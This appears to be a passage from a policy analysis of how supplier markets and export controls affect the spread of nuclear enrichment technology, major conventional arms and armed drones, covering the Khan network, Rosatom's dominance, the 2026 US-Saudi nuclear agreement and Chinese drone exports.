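Several of the failures also have other explanations. South Korea gave up under American pressure, Iraq's project ended after the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. The decline in success also coincides with the suppliers' cartel, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed in 1975. Half of the ten later projects began before then, but all ten ran at least partly after it. Hymans claims that his theory explains at least as much as export controls do, but Fuhrmann objects that Hymans's evidence does not establish this.

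South Africa faced sanctions and still finished in five years, which suggests that a well-run state can get past restrictions that stop a badly run one. Kemp accepts this for a few countries. He told MIT News that internal weaknesses seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Hymans thinks many more would-be nuclear states have the same problem. If he is right, controls might matter most in the states least able to do without help, even though the technology is no longer out of reach in principle.

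### When foreign help slows a programme

Montgomery argues that foreign help often fails to overcome these weaknesses and can even make matters worse. Blueprints and parts do not include what he calls tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A supplied design may also depend on industries that the buyer doesn't have. States often ask for help because their own organisations are weak, and those same organisations would have to put the help to use.

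His main example is the Khan network, which many people believe greatly accelerated proliferation. Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine and had to revise its whole enrichment programme when it switched to Khan's plans. Iran and Libya then bought the same difficult design, in some cases with used or broken parts. Khan himself said that both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

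Pakistan took six years when the average was two, which shows that stolen plans did not guarantee a quick result. The difference does not show how much Khan's designs delayed Pakistan, because the countries that took two years may have had better engineers, and nobody knows how long Pakistan would have needed for its simpler machine.

Legal help can also have unexpected effects. Hymans argues that civil nuclear cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists a way to move abroad, so few remained to build a bomb when Tito wanted one. Fuhrmann, in McAllister and colleagues, doubts that this happened in many countries and cites India as a developing country that clearly benefited from civil assistance. Hymans answers that India had unusually strong institutions. But India and Yugoslavia score about the same on the index of government capacity he used, which he concedes is crude. He also cites Montgomery's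 earlier statistical study, *Stop Helping Me*, which supports his view that badly managed projects gain much less from assistance and may suffer from it.

This evidence qualifies Kroenig's finding that sensitive assistance is an important cause of proliferation. Montgomery notes that there were at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. Help from the Soviet Union or France came with experienced people, whereas Khan's customers got far less guidance. The quality of the help probably matters as much as the buyer's ability to use it.

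Montgomery expects new technologies to change little for similar reasons. 3D printing might make parts easier to produce in secret, but it requires considerable skill, and exporters already control some of the materials. Artificial intelligence could help engineers design components, but it could also help analysts find hidden plants. Governments have usually responded to new routes to the bomb by tightening the rules, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and the Khan network. But his latest references date from 2023, so his judgement on artificial intelligence does not account for the much more capable systems released since.

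### Prevention, delay and detection

Supplier refusal alone has not clearly prevented any determined state from getting the bomb. Libya comes closest, having spent 33 years on a nuclear project, by Hymans's count, and ended it with nothing. But Libya was also badly governed, and Montgomery thinks it may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away. Refusal may also have discouraged other governments from ever starting, but those governments would not appear in a study of programmes that did start.

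A refusal is more likely to delay a state than to stop it. The delay is the time the state takes by its substitute route minus the time it would have taken with a purchased plant. Historians can observe only the first. Successful projects begun since 1970 took about ten years longer on average than earlier ones, but bad management and weaker industries must account for some of that, so refusals alone probably added less. A refusal would delay a state only a little if it could make its own centrifuges in two years, but might delay it a good deal if it spent six years on a stolen design.

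The best evidence concerns detection, and most of it comes from the Khan network. Khan's customers used similar centrifuges and needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. Montgomery reports that American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They tracked one consignment from the factory to the ship *BBC China*, and its interception in 2003 helped expose the network and its customers. Knowledge of the centrifuges later helped sabotage Iran's programme, including through the computer virus Stuxnet. It also gave other governments time to negotiate while the Iranian programme was small and the Libyan one hardly existed. Montgomery concludes that, on balance, the spread of these centrifuges slowed proliferation.

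This advantage depends on the state needing to buy abroad. Kemp points out that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect, and a programme that imports nothing leaves even fewer clues. Stricter controls could therefore push a capable state towards the route outsiders are least likely to notice. When North Korea began making more of its own equipment, Kemp and a colleague had to look for signs in journal articles, research reports and patents, a method he described to MIT News.

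Even a programme that other governments have detected can succeed if they don't act in time. Britain was suspicious of Pakistan's purchases early on, but Pakistan still built a bomb. Before North Korea could make centrifuges itself, it ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions pointed to a centrifuge programme. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the North Korean programme if they had handled that intelligence better.

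## Who dominates nuclear supply now, and are the controls holding?

The United States organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, when it was still the leading exporter of reactors. Russia is now the leading exporter and also has more enrichment capacity than any other country. But in 2026 the United States came closer than any other supplier to breaking with the group's rules, by agreeing to consider an enrichment plant for Saudi Arabia.

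### Shares of the market

Four companies own nearly all the world's capacity to enrich uranium for power stations. Siddi and Silvan (2024), in *Nuclear energy and international relations*, give these shares, from research published in 2023:

| Company | Home governments | Share of enrichment capacity (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 43 |
| Urenco | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | 32 |
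| Orano | France | 12 |
| China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) | China | 12 |

They also cite an estimate of 46 per cent for Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs everything from uranium mines to nuclear weapons plants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the four shares is 43² + 32² + 12² + 12² = 3,161, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Counting Urenco and Orano as one seller, because their governments are allies, raises the index to 3,929 and gives the pair a 44 per cent share, about the same as Rosatom's.

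Rosatom's lead is larger in reactors, where it won 23 of the 31 orders placed worldwide between 2009 and 2018. Miller and Volpe (2022), in *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, count construction starts instead. Of the 33 exported reactors on which work has begun since 2000, Russia and China supplied 19. The United States supplied four, all in China. Rosatom's share looks smaller on this measure, partly because the count starts earlier and partly because some orders never lead to construction.

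### How the United States lost its lead

American firms' share of reactor exports in the non-communist world fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to 39 per cent in 1978–80. Miller and Volpe attribute the decline mainly to domestic politics. In the 1950s and 1960s the US government had paid for reactor research, limited firms' liability for accidents and sold fuel cheaply to foreign customers. Then opposition to nuclear power grew, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry's main ally in government. The number of new plants that American utilities planned to build dropped from 125 that year to two by 1984.

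American fuel exports also suffered in the mid-1970s, because enrichment plants had no capacity left for new foreign customers and Congress blocked plans to expand them. By 1977 the Soviet Union was supplying most of the European Community's enriched uranium, which had once come only from the United States.

American firms also lost business because of stricter export rules. A 1978 law required foreign customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities and to get American permission before reprocessing fuel. Most competing exporters asked for less. In 1980 Congress's auditors concluded that tighter export policies were a significant reason the United States had lost reactor contracts in Brazil and Iran to West Germany. Gheorghe's theory predicts this result when one seller insists on conditions and its rivals don't.

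American enrichment declined further after the Cold War. Russian plants used much less electricity than American ones and could charge less. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia also diluted uranium from Soviet warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations, at prices American producers could not match. The last American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013, although Urenco still runs one in the United States.

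### How Rosatom took over

In 2006 the Russian government set aside $54 billion for its nuclear industry, including $17 billion to build twelve reactors abroad. A year later it made Rosatom a state corporation, which could then offer loans that private competitors could not. Bangladesh, for example, borrowed 90 per cent of the cost of its plant, repayable over 28 years at no more than 4 per cent interest. Rosatom also trains the customer's staff, supplies the fuel and takes back the spent fuel. In Turkey it will own and operate the plant.

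Miller and Volpe give two general reasons for the change. After 1991 the United States had no equal to compete with for influence, while a weaker rival such as Russia had good reason to seek influence through nuclear exports. Autocratic governments also find it easier to keep subsidising an unpopular industry. The second claim is hard to test with only two countries. Russia's nuclear industry did decline while the country was more democratic, but it was also recovering from Chernobyl and the collapse of the Soviet economy. State backing may matter more than autocracy. France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO, both state-controlled companies from democracies, were among the four firms that Saudi Arabia invited to bid for its first two power reactors.

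Rosatom's business model gives it some reason to guard against proliferation, although some American officials and analysts fear that Russian and Chinese exporters will be careless about it. The company makes money by supplying fuel for a reactor's whole life, and a customer that enriches its own uranium no longer needs that fuel. When Rosatom takes back spent fuel, it also removes the plutonium from the customer's territory.

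Russia could use this dependence to put pressure on its customers, but Siddi and Silvan think it would gain little. World enrichment capacity exceeds demand by about 20 per cent. If Rosatom stopped all deliveries, its competitors, which have 57 per cent of capacity, would cover about 68 per cent of demand (0.57 × 1.2). The shortfall would be smaller than this implies, because Rosatom would still supply Russia's own reactors and most power stations keep at least a year's fuel in stock. Customers would use that time to look for other suppliers, as several European countries began to do after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hungary is more exposed because only Rosatom makes fuel for the two reactors the country is adding.

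Siddi and Silvan found in 2024 that Russia had not used its nuclear exports to coerce customers, even Western ones. That November, Russia did restrict sales of enriched uranium to the United States in response to an American import ban, but allowed licensed exceptions.

### Why there are so few enrichment firms

Rothwell (2009), in *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, gives two reasons why four firms dominate the market. The first is that larger plants cost less per unit of output. If, for illustration, doubling a plant's capacity raised its total cost by only 80 per cent, each unit would cost 10 per cent less, and after three doublings 27 per cent less. A country with a plant one-eighth the size of its competitors' would then pay about 37 per cent more per unit.

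The second reason is that governments with enrichment plants strongly discourage other countries from building them. This shields the four firms from new competitors in a way that no competition authority would normally allow. A national government would regulate or nationalise such an industry, and Rothwell suggests that this one might need international regulation. He wants the market concentrated enough to keep out entrants that would spread the technology, but diverse enough that no national group can dictate prices, contract terms or non-proliferation policy.

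There were also four leading firms in 2009, but one of them was American and CNNC was not among them. The United States has since lost its direct place in the group.

Buyers pay higher prices when a few suppliers dominate the market, and some may decide to enrich uranium themselves. High prices alone are a poor reason to do so, since the price of enrichment has little effect on the cost of electricity. Fear of being cut off for political reasons is a better reason, because a dispute with a supplier could outlast a country's fuel stocks, which would keep its reactors running for about a year.

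### Fuel guarantees and shared plants

Fuel guarantees are meant to remove a country's fear of being cut off by its suppliers. Two reserves of low-enriched uranium, one at Angarsk in Russia and the other in Kazakhstan, can supply a country as a last resort at the request of the IAEA's director general. A government that can count on such a reserve has less need for its own enrichment plant. If it still insists on one, other states have more reason to suspect that it wants the ability to make nuclear weapons.

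Several governments share the ownership and output of a multinational plant, so none of them can easily start making bomb material without the others noticing. Three governments already back Urenco, but joint ownership did not stop A. Q. Khan from copying its designs in the Netherlands.

Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, has revived the idea for the Gulf, proposing a regional fuel cycle with extensive checks on all possible Saudi nuclear sites, according to EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. Shared supply would meet Saudi Arabia's need for reactor fuel, but in 2023 its energy minister said the country planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and export fuel. Its crown prince has also said it would get a bomb if Iran did, a motive that fuel guarantees cannot address.

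### What the Saudi agreement settles

American nuclear exports require a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade because it would not give up enrichment and reprocessing. It also refused the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to places the state has not declared. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the deal, reports that the Trump administration dropped both demands before the two governments signed the agreement in July 2026.

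As late as November 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association noted that he might have meant only a preliminary declaration.

The agreement does not itself transfer any enrichment technology. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense, and can then agree in writing to go ahead. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a second study. These limits leave less margin than they seem to. By the standard formula for enrichment work, with waste at 0.3 per cent uranium-235, uranium at 5 per cent has already had about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and uranium at 20 per cent has had nearly nine-tenths.

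Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. This would let the United States keep some of the influence that a seller normally loses once a plant starts working. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak, or that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. Saudi Arabia might struggle to run it without the operators' practical knowledge, but would have working machines to learn from.

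Instead of applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA would carry out extra inspections only at sites involved in American-Saudi cooperation. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026), called this "a revolutionary new approach" because the United States was willing to transfer highly sensitive technology with less oversight than usual. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never directly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons. However, a private American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant.

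In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to come into force later that month, but said the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it difficult to carry out. President Trump has said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but its text contains no such condition.

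Competition may help explain the American concessions. Saudi Arabia had long said that it could work with China or Russia instead, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Both countries already had nuclear cooperation with the kingdom, but neither had supplied enrichment technology by September 2026, and the Arms Control Association doubts that either would have. In Gheorghe's theory, the threat can still work if the seller fears losing the contract. But the administration also wanted reactor sales for American companies and closer ties with Saudi Arabia, so it might have made the concessions without a rival bidder.

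### South Korea's talks

South Korea has a large nuclear industry and wants more freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Its current agreement lets it enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20 per cent, but only if a joint commission approves. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process that could lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* reports that the first formal talks took place in June 2026. South Korean officials kept these civil questions separate from their plans for nuclear-powered submarines, which need their own agreement.

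The talks had settled little by late October. An American official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* saw opportunities for cooperation but said "there are a lot of issues" to work through. South Korea still needed American consent. The Arms Control Association reports that any South Korean enrichment programme would not include American technology transfers. The United States would be lifting a restriction, a smaller step than supplying a plant.

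The Saudi deal has made it harder for the United States to refuse similar terms to other countries. Four days after the two governments announced it, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the deal strengthened South Korea's case. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that its agreement can be revised if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms. One concession could therefore lead to another even if no new supplier enters the market.

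### Can the suppliers' group still hold its members together?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including Russia and China. In 2011 they agreed to approve enrichment and reprocessing exports only if the buyer had the Additional Protocol in force or, until it did, applied other suitable safeguards in cooperation with the IAEA, such as a regional accounting system that the agency's board had approved.

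The Arms Control Association thinks the Saudi arrangement conflicts with this rule. The rule's exception is for a buyer that has yet to bring the protocol into force, and the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol. American officials might argue that the exception still applies because the IAEA's board must approve the new inspections. The administration's official assessment to Congress does not address the conflict.

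The group has settled contested questions before, adopting the 2011 rule and giving the United States the special approval it needed for nuclear trade with India. The United States pressed for both decisions, and both came before 2014, when Gheorghe thinks American predominance began to end. They are therefore poor evidence that the group could reach such agreements now. It could hardly tighten the rule against the Saudi deal, because changes need unanimity and the United States would have to vote against its own policy. It also cannot block the deal, because its guidelines are not binding.

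Gheorghe predicted that controls would weaken and nuclear weapons would spread faster as rivalry among great powers grew. Miller and Volpe also see a change in 2014, but to a world with two great powers, the United States and China, rather than several. Gheorghe's theory predicts more proliferation with either two or several great powers, if their rivalry is intense.

These negotiations have not produced the predicted surge in transfers. By late 2026 the United States had not supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to Saudi Arabia or South Korea. Two buyers are too few to represent the whole market, and a proper test would extend Gheorghe's count of sales beyond 2014. But a surge should appear early in Saudi Arabia, which has money, a declared interest in enrichment and several suppliers competing to build its reactors.

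However, the conditions of sale have loosened, and sales could rise later. If the agreement enters into force in December 2026, the joint study will run until about the end of 2028, and a plant would take years more to build. Other exporters could cite the American exception before then, when their own allies ask for the same technology.

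## Does a dominant arms exporter slow the spread of weapons?

The United States has lost its lead in nuclear exports, but in conventional arms it is further ahead of its competitors than it was ten years ago. If one supplier can restrain a market that contains many others, the effect should show in the arms trade. Caverley, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, argues in *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons* (2017) that American market power slows the spread of dangerous technology and reduces what developing countries spend on weapons, even though the United States uses that power for its own political ends.

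Jonathan Caverley focuses on tanks, aircraft, warships and missiles, and the munitions and support they need. In Carnegie Council's *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons with Jonathan D. Caverley* (2017), an interview about his article, he places these between rifles, which almost anyone can make, and nuclear weapons, which are hard to make and far more destructive. He adds that the F-35, the American fighter that many allies are buying, is much harder to produce than a nuclear weapon.

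### The case for an uncompetitive market

Like Gheorghe on nuclear technology, Caverley expects competition among sellers to give buyers better terms. When buyers have few sellers to choose from, they pay more, order less and find it harder to insist that the seller transfer technology along with the weapons.

South Korea shows how a choice of sellers can lead to technology transfer. *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, a late-1990s article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Taiwan and Japan got nearly all their imported arms from the United States in 1992–94. South Korea got more than half of its arms elsewhere, and it favored suppliers that would transfer technology over those with the best-performing products. It is now the world's ninth-largest arms exporter. American firms transferred technology to South Korea too, so competition was not the only cause.

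Caverley argues that the United States takes much of its advantage as political influence rather than as money, as a monopolist normally would, and leaves buyers some of the gain in return for an unequal relationship. Most American sales go through a programme in which the Defense Department manages the contract. The buyer pays the same price as the American forces for the same weapon, plus an administrative fee, so there is little room for bribes and agents' commissions. The United States also reserves the right to check how the buyer uses the weapons and whether it has passed them on.

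The United States can impose such terms partly because its arms firms have such a large home market. In 2014, a low point for American defence spending, it spent about $100 billion on buying weapons, roughly 15 per cent more than Russia's entire military budget. Countries such as Sweden have to export to sustain their arms industries, and Caverley thinks this gives them a reason to keep export rules lax.

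The United States could reduce the number of weapons buyers get by charging monopoly prices. If it instead charges less to gain influence, buyers can afford more weapons, and any restraint must come from the conditions of sale. That restraint lasts only as long as American governments want to use their influence to limit the spread of weapons.

American firms don't behave as one seller either. *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation* describes how foreign governments played American contractors off against each other while the rules barred the US government from favouring one of them. Taxpayers had paid for most of the research, so a firm could profit from selling technology for far less than it had cost to develop. In the article's example, a company sells Japan the results of a $4 billion public investment for $800 million.

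### How dominant is the United States?

When Caverley wrote, the United States had about a third of the market, Russia had 20 to 23 per cent, and China, Germany, France and Britain had around 5 per cent each. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which measures the volume of deliveries in a common unit rather than their price.

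| Exporter | Share in 2016–20 (per cent) | Share in 2021–25 (per cent) | Combat aircraft on order, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 42 | 936 |
| France | 8.8 | 9.8 | At least 180 |
| Russia | 21 | 6.8 | At least 68 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5.7 | None |
| China | 5.5 | 5.6 | 90 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 5.1 | 69 |
| Israel | 3.1 | 4.4 | None |
| Britain | 3.3 | 3.4 | 20 |
| South Korea | 2.6 | 3.0 | 88 |
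| Spain | 2.4 | 2.3 | None |

The shares of the 25 largest exporters give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,050, up from about 1,920 for the same countries five years earlier. The market barely counts as highly concentrated at that level, and a buyer of ordinary weapons can choose among 66 exporting states. Combat aircraft are more concentrated, with the United States holding nearly two-thirds of the ten leading exporters' orders. Together with France, Italy, Britain and South Korea, it holds about 89 per cent. A government that all five refuse can turn to Russia or China, which hold the other 11 per cent.

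How large a share amounts to dominance is a matter of opinion. In 2012 Caverley and Ethan Kapstein argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States had squandered a monopoly it had held in the 1990s. Makienko, writing from a Moscow research centre, replied in *Arms Persist* (2012) that it had not.

In the latest figures, total arms transfers grew by 9.2 per cent as the American share rose. Without deliveries to Ukraine, whose share of world imports went from 0.1 to 9.7 per cent after Russia's invasion, the total would have fallen by about 1 per cent. Changes in demand this large make it hard to tell from the totals whether supplier concentration restrains the trade.

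### Controlling what allies sell

A dominant supplier can also restrict other countries' exports. If a foreign weapon contains American parts or technology, its maker generally needs American permission to sell it abroad. Current American rules on AI chips partly follow the same principle.

South Korea ran into this rule in 2015, when it wanted to sell Uzbekistan the T-50, a supersonic training jet. Korea Aerospace Industries had developed the jet with the American company Lockheed Martin, and it uses a General Electric engine. The United States refused permission. It could block the sale without persuading South Korea that the sale was unwise, because Korea Aerospace Industries could hardly deliver the jet without an engine.

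The United States had to apply more pressure to restrict Israel's sales to China, which Caverley cites alongside the T-50, because Israel had developed the products itself. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system after the United States objected. A second dispute concerned the Harpy, an attack drone that Israel had sold to China in the 1990s and was now servicing. The United States cut back its cooperation with Israel on new weapons, and in 2005 the two governments reached an agreement on Israeli arms sales to China.

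Both countries depend heavily on the United States, which supplied 93 per cent of South Korea's arms imports and 68 per cent of Israel's in 2021–25. These cases show that the United States can block an ally's sale when it cares enough, but not how often it does so. An ally may never propose a sale that it expects the United States to block.

The same trade in components helps allies become competitors. *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation* points out that a European manufacturer can buy an American radar for little more than it costs to produce. The manufacturer can then offer an advanced fighter without paying to develop the radar. Every such sale gives the United States a possible veto over the finished aircraft, but also adds an aircraft to the market. South Korea's arms imports fell by 54 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, partly because it can now make more of its own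 weapons. If it learns to make engines as well, the American veto will weaken.

Caverley would go further and bring friendly exporters into a cartel. The United States, Britain, France and Germany together had about half the market in 2017, and he suggests giving such countries a larger share in return for restraint. For example, he would have the United States buy Norway's Joint Strike Missile, because a firm that sells 80 per cent of its output to one customer in effect works for that customer. North America and Western Europe have since reached a combined share of 74 per cent, but their countries still compete with each other for the richest buyers.

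### When the dominant supplier wants to sell

American dominance of the arms trade slows the spread of weapons only if the United States is willing to turn customers away. It delivered major arms to 99 states in 2021–25, and its exports grew by 27 per cent, or about 15 per cent excluding Ukraine. In May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Washington approved sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, according to Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026). The Secretary of State declared an emergency and waived the usual congressional review. Nearly half the money was for Qatar's Patriot air defences, which are less worrying than bombers, but the waiver removed one of the domestic checks on American sales.

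When the United States holds back, other exporters may take the business. The Obama administration limited some sales to Egypt and Saudi Arabia. According to Caverley, American arms agreements with Middle Eastern buyers fell by 37 per cent over about five years, while those of France, Germany, Italy and Britain tripled and Russia's quadrupled. The United States then became more willing to sell. Three of those four European countries were the partners Caverley had in mind for his cartel.

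He accepts that this happens, particularly in the Gulf, where rich buyers have several suppliers to choose from. But he argues that the United States can refuse smaller customers, such as Thailand or Nigeria, with little effect on the market. He also thinks that selling to an unattractive government with conditions attached is better than leaving the sale to Russia. That may be right, but it is an argument for influencing how buyers use weapons and doesn't show that fewer weapons spread.

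Caverley also cites evidence about who buys American arms. Developing countries received 68 per cent of American exports, while the next-lowest share was Germany's, at 82 per cent. Several statistical studies have linked American exports to buyers' respect for human rights, but Caverley notes that Jennifer Erickson found little connection.

Finally, he argues that even a United States with no interest in human rights or regional stability would restrict the trade by charging high prices and keeping competitors out. But a monopolist that ignores the harm its weapons cause would still sell more than one that takes it into account. High prices also would not keep weapons from the wealthiest governments, however dangerous they are.

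### Why the United States refused to sell drones

Armed drones are the hardest case for Caverley's argument, because the United States had the best ones, refused almost all buyers and still could not stop their spread. It refused mainly because of the 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Washington Institute (2025) describes as an informal political agreement to limit the spread of missiles. The regime now has 35 members.

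The regime's strictest rules apply to Category I systems, which can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for these systems, so they normally refuse to export them. The founders were worried about missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) explains that the founders included drones because most drones at the time flew one-way missions to test missiles or watched targets at very short range.

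Later drones could stay in the air for a day, fire missiles and return to base, but large ones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper still fell into Category I. The United States followed the rule closely. From 2011 to 2019 it exported armed drones only to France, which at one point needed American permission to deploy them.

The regime did much less to restrain other sellers:

- China is not a member. It says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits.
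- Israel, which has long been a leading exporter of drones, is not a member either.
- Turkey joined in 1997, but its Bayraktar TB2 is lighter and has a shorter range than the Reaper, so the strictest rules do not apply to it, according to a Reuters report carried by the Greek site Reporter.gr.
- Iran is outside the regime and supplies armed groups as well as states.

Feldstein (2023), in *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics*, attributes the growth in drone exports mainly to Iran, Israel and Turkey, which sell capable drones cheaply and with few restrictions. Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, cite data in which Turkey ranks first, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel, but note that the figures vary by source. According to CSIS's *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military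 UAS*, recorded transfers of military drones and loitering munitions (which circle before diving on a target) rose from 736 in 2001–10 to 1,734 in 2011–20.

### What China's entry changed

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann count 18 more countries that obtained them by 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. They note in their article, reprinted in the magazine Majalla, that nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones.

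Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, examine which countries pursued and obtained armed drones in each year from 1994 to 2019. Security threats such as terrorism made a difference, and states seeking higher status were more likely to pursue the drones. Democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Horowitz and his coauthors attribute this change to China's entry into the market.

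ThePrint reports their estimate that non-democracies were over four times more likely than democracies to pursue the drones after China began exporting. Their own article gives a figure of more than eight times for acquiring them. If the two figures are comparable, a non-democracy that sought armed drones was about twice as likely to get them as a democracy that did. Some governments may also have started seeking armed drones only once they knew someone would sell them.

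China's entry is a plausible explanation, but the timing doesn't prove it, because non-democracies also had new reasons to want armed drones. By 2011 American strikes had shown what the drones could do, and several Arab governments soon faced uprisings or civil wars. China's customer list is more direct evidence that supply mattered. It includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which could already buy American fighters but not American armed drones. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) counts about 18 buyers of Chinese armed drones, of which only Pakistan is a major customer for China's other weapons.

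If China had not sold to its 11 customers and none of them had found another seller, there would have been seven new owners by 2019 instead of 18. Some would probably have bought from Turkey or Israel, or built their own, so China's effect was smaller than that. But a single new exporter still seems to have made a large difference.

*Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report by the Washington research centre CNAS, concluded that drones would inevitably spread further. More than 30 countries already had armed drones or were developing them. On its website, CNAS argues that American restrictions did not significantly slow the spread, because buyers could go to China or Israel. The restrictions may have slowed it for a while, since only two other countries had armed drones ten years after American forces began using them in 2001. But part of that delay came from the time other countries needed to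 develop their own.

Caverley quotes an Israeli expert who blames the rise of Chinese armed drones on the United States' self-imposed limits. Caverley finds this a little disingenuous, because the same limits did much to make Israel the leading drone exporter.

### Owning drones and using them well

Counting the states that own a weapon can exaggerate how far military power has spread. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that industrial, organisational and infrastructural obstacles stop many states from making full use of drones. A country needs an experienced aerospace industry to build an advanced drone, and trained crews, secure long-distance communications and analysts who can identify targets from hours of video to use it well. A state can buy the aircraft in a single deal, but it may take years to develop the people and systems needed to operate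 it effectively.

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann were also sceptical, expecting drones to be useful against terrorists and domestic opponents but rarely decisive in wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down.

Both studies appeared before Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020, in which Turkish drones destroyed many tanks and artillery pieces. The war shows that a state of modest size can use drones effectively, at least with a supplier's help. Armenia's air defences dated from the Soviet period, however, so the war does not show what drones would do against a modern military. One-way attack drones, such as those Iran has supplied to Russia, remove some of the obstacles that Gilli and Gilli describe, because they don't have to return and can hit a fixed target without a crew watching through a camera.

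### The United States returns to the market

American governments have gradually given up their refusal to export Category I drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some of these drones as the less restricted Category II, provided they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour. The Biden administration kept this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

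On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters, case by case and without a presumption of denial. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones, which it had requested that spring. An American official had earlier told Reuters that the United States aimed to become the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

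The United States changed its interpretation without waiting for the other 34 members, which may make it harder to object if one of them does the same. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change modest and wants more radical reform, arguing that selected sales of American drones and missiles are now part of the solution. Caverley's reasoning partly supports this, since a buyer of Reapers depends on the United States for spare parts and ammunition and has to accept its conditions. But American sales in 2026 will not remove the Turkish and Chinese suppliers that emerged in the meantime, and will add another seller to a competitive market, which Caverley warns against.

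### Why fighters stayed scarcer than drones

The cost of entering the market explains much of the difference. Caverley (2007) argued in *United States Hegemony and the New Economics of Defense* that complexity and economies of scale tend to make modern weapons production a monopoly. A fighter manufacturer must pay for years of research before it sells any aircraft, and the cost per aircraft falls steeply as production grows. India has a large defence industry but still faces long production delays at home, and it has ordered or plans to order up to 140 combat aircraft from France. Turkey and Iran became important drone exporters without first exporting modern fighters.

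Fighters also tie the buyer to the seller for longer, because they need spare parts, munitions and upgrades for decades, and the seller can withhold any of these. Large drones create a similar dependence, as France found with its Reapers. Small or one-way drones create much less, because replacing one costs less than maintaining a fighter.

Drone parts are also easier to replace. A fighter needs a high-performance jet engine that few companies can make, whereas many drones fly with small piston engines and commercial electronics. Canada suspended exports of the camera that guided the TB2's weapons after Azerbaijan used the drone in 2020, and Turkey switched to a domestic one. South Korea had no such substitute for the T-50's engine.

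The United States also treated fighters and armed drones differently, which makes the two cases harder to compare. It sold fighters to many countries with conditions attached, but refused nearly everyone who asked for an armed drone. If it had offered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates Reapers on the same terms as fighters, China might have found fewer customers. But the Saudi and Emirati governments would still have had armed drones, perhaps sooner.

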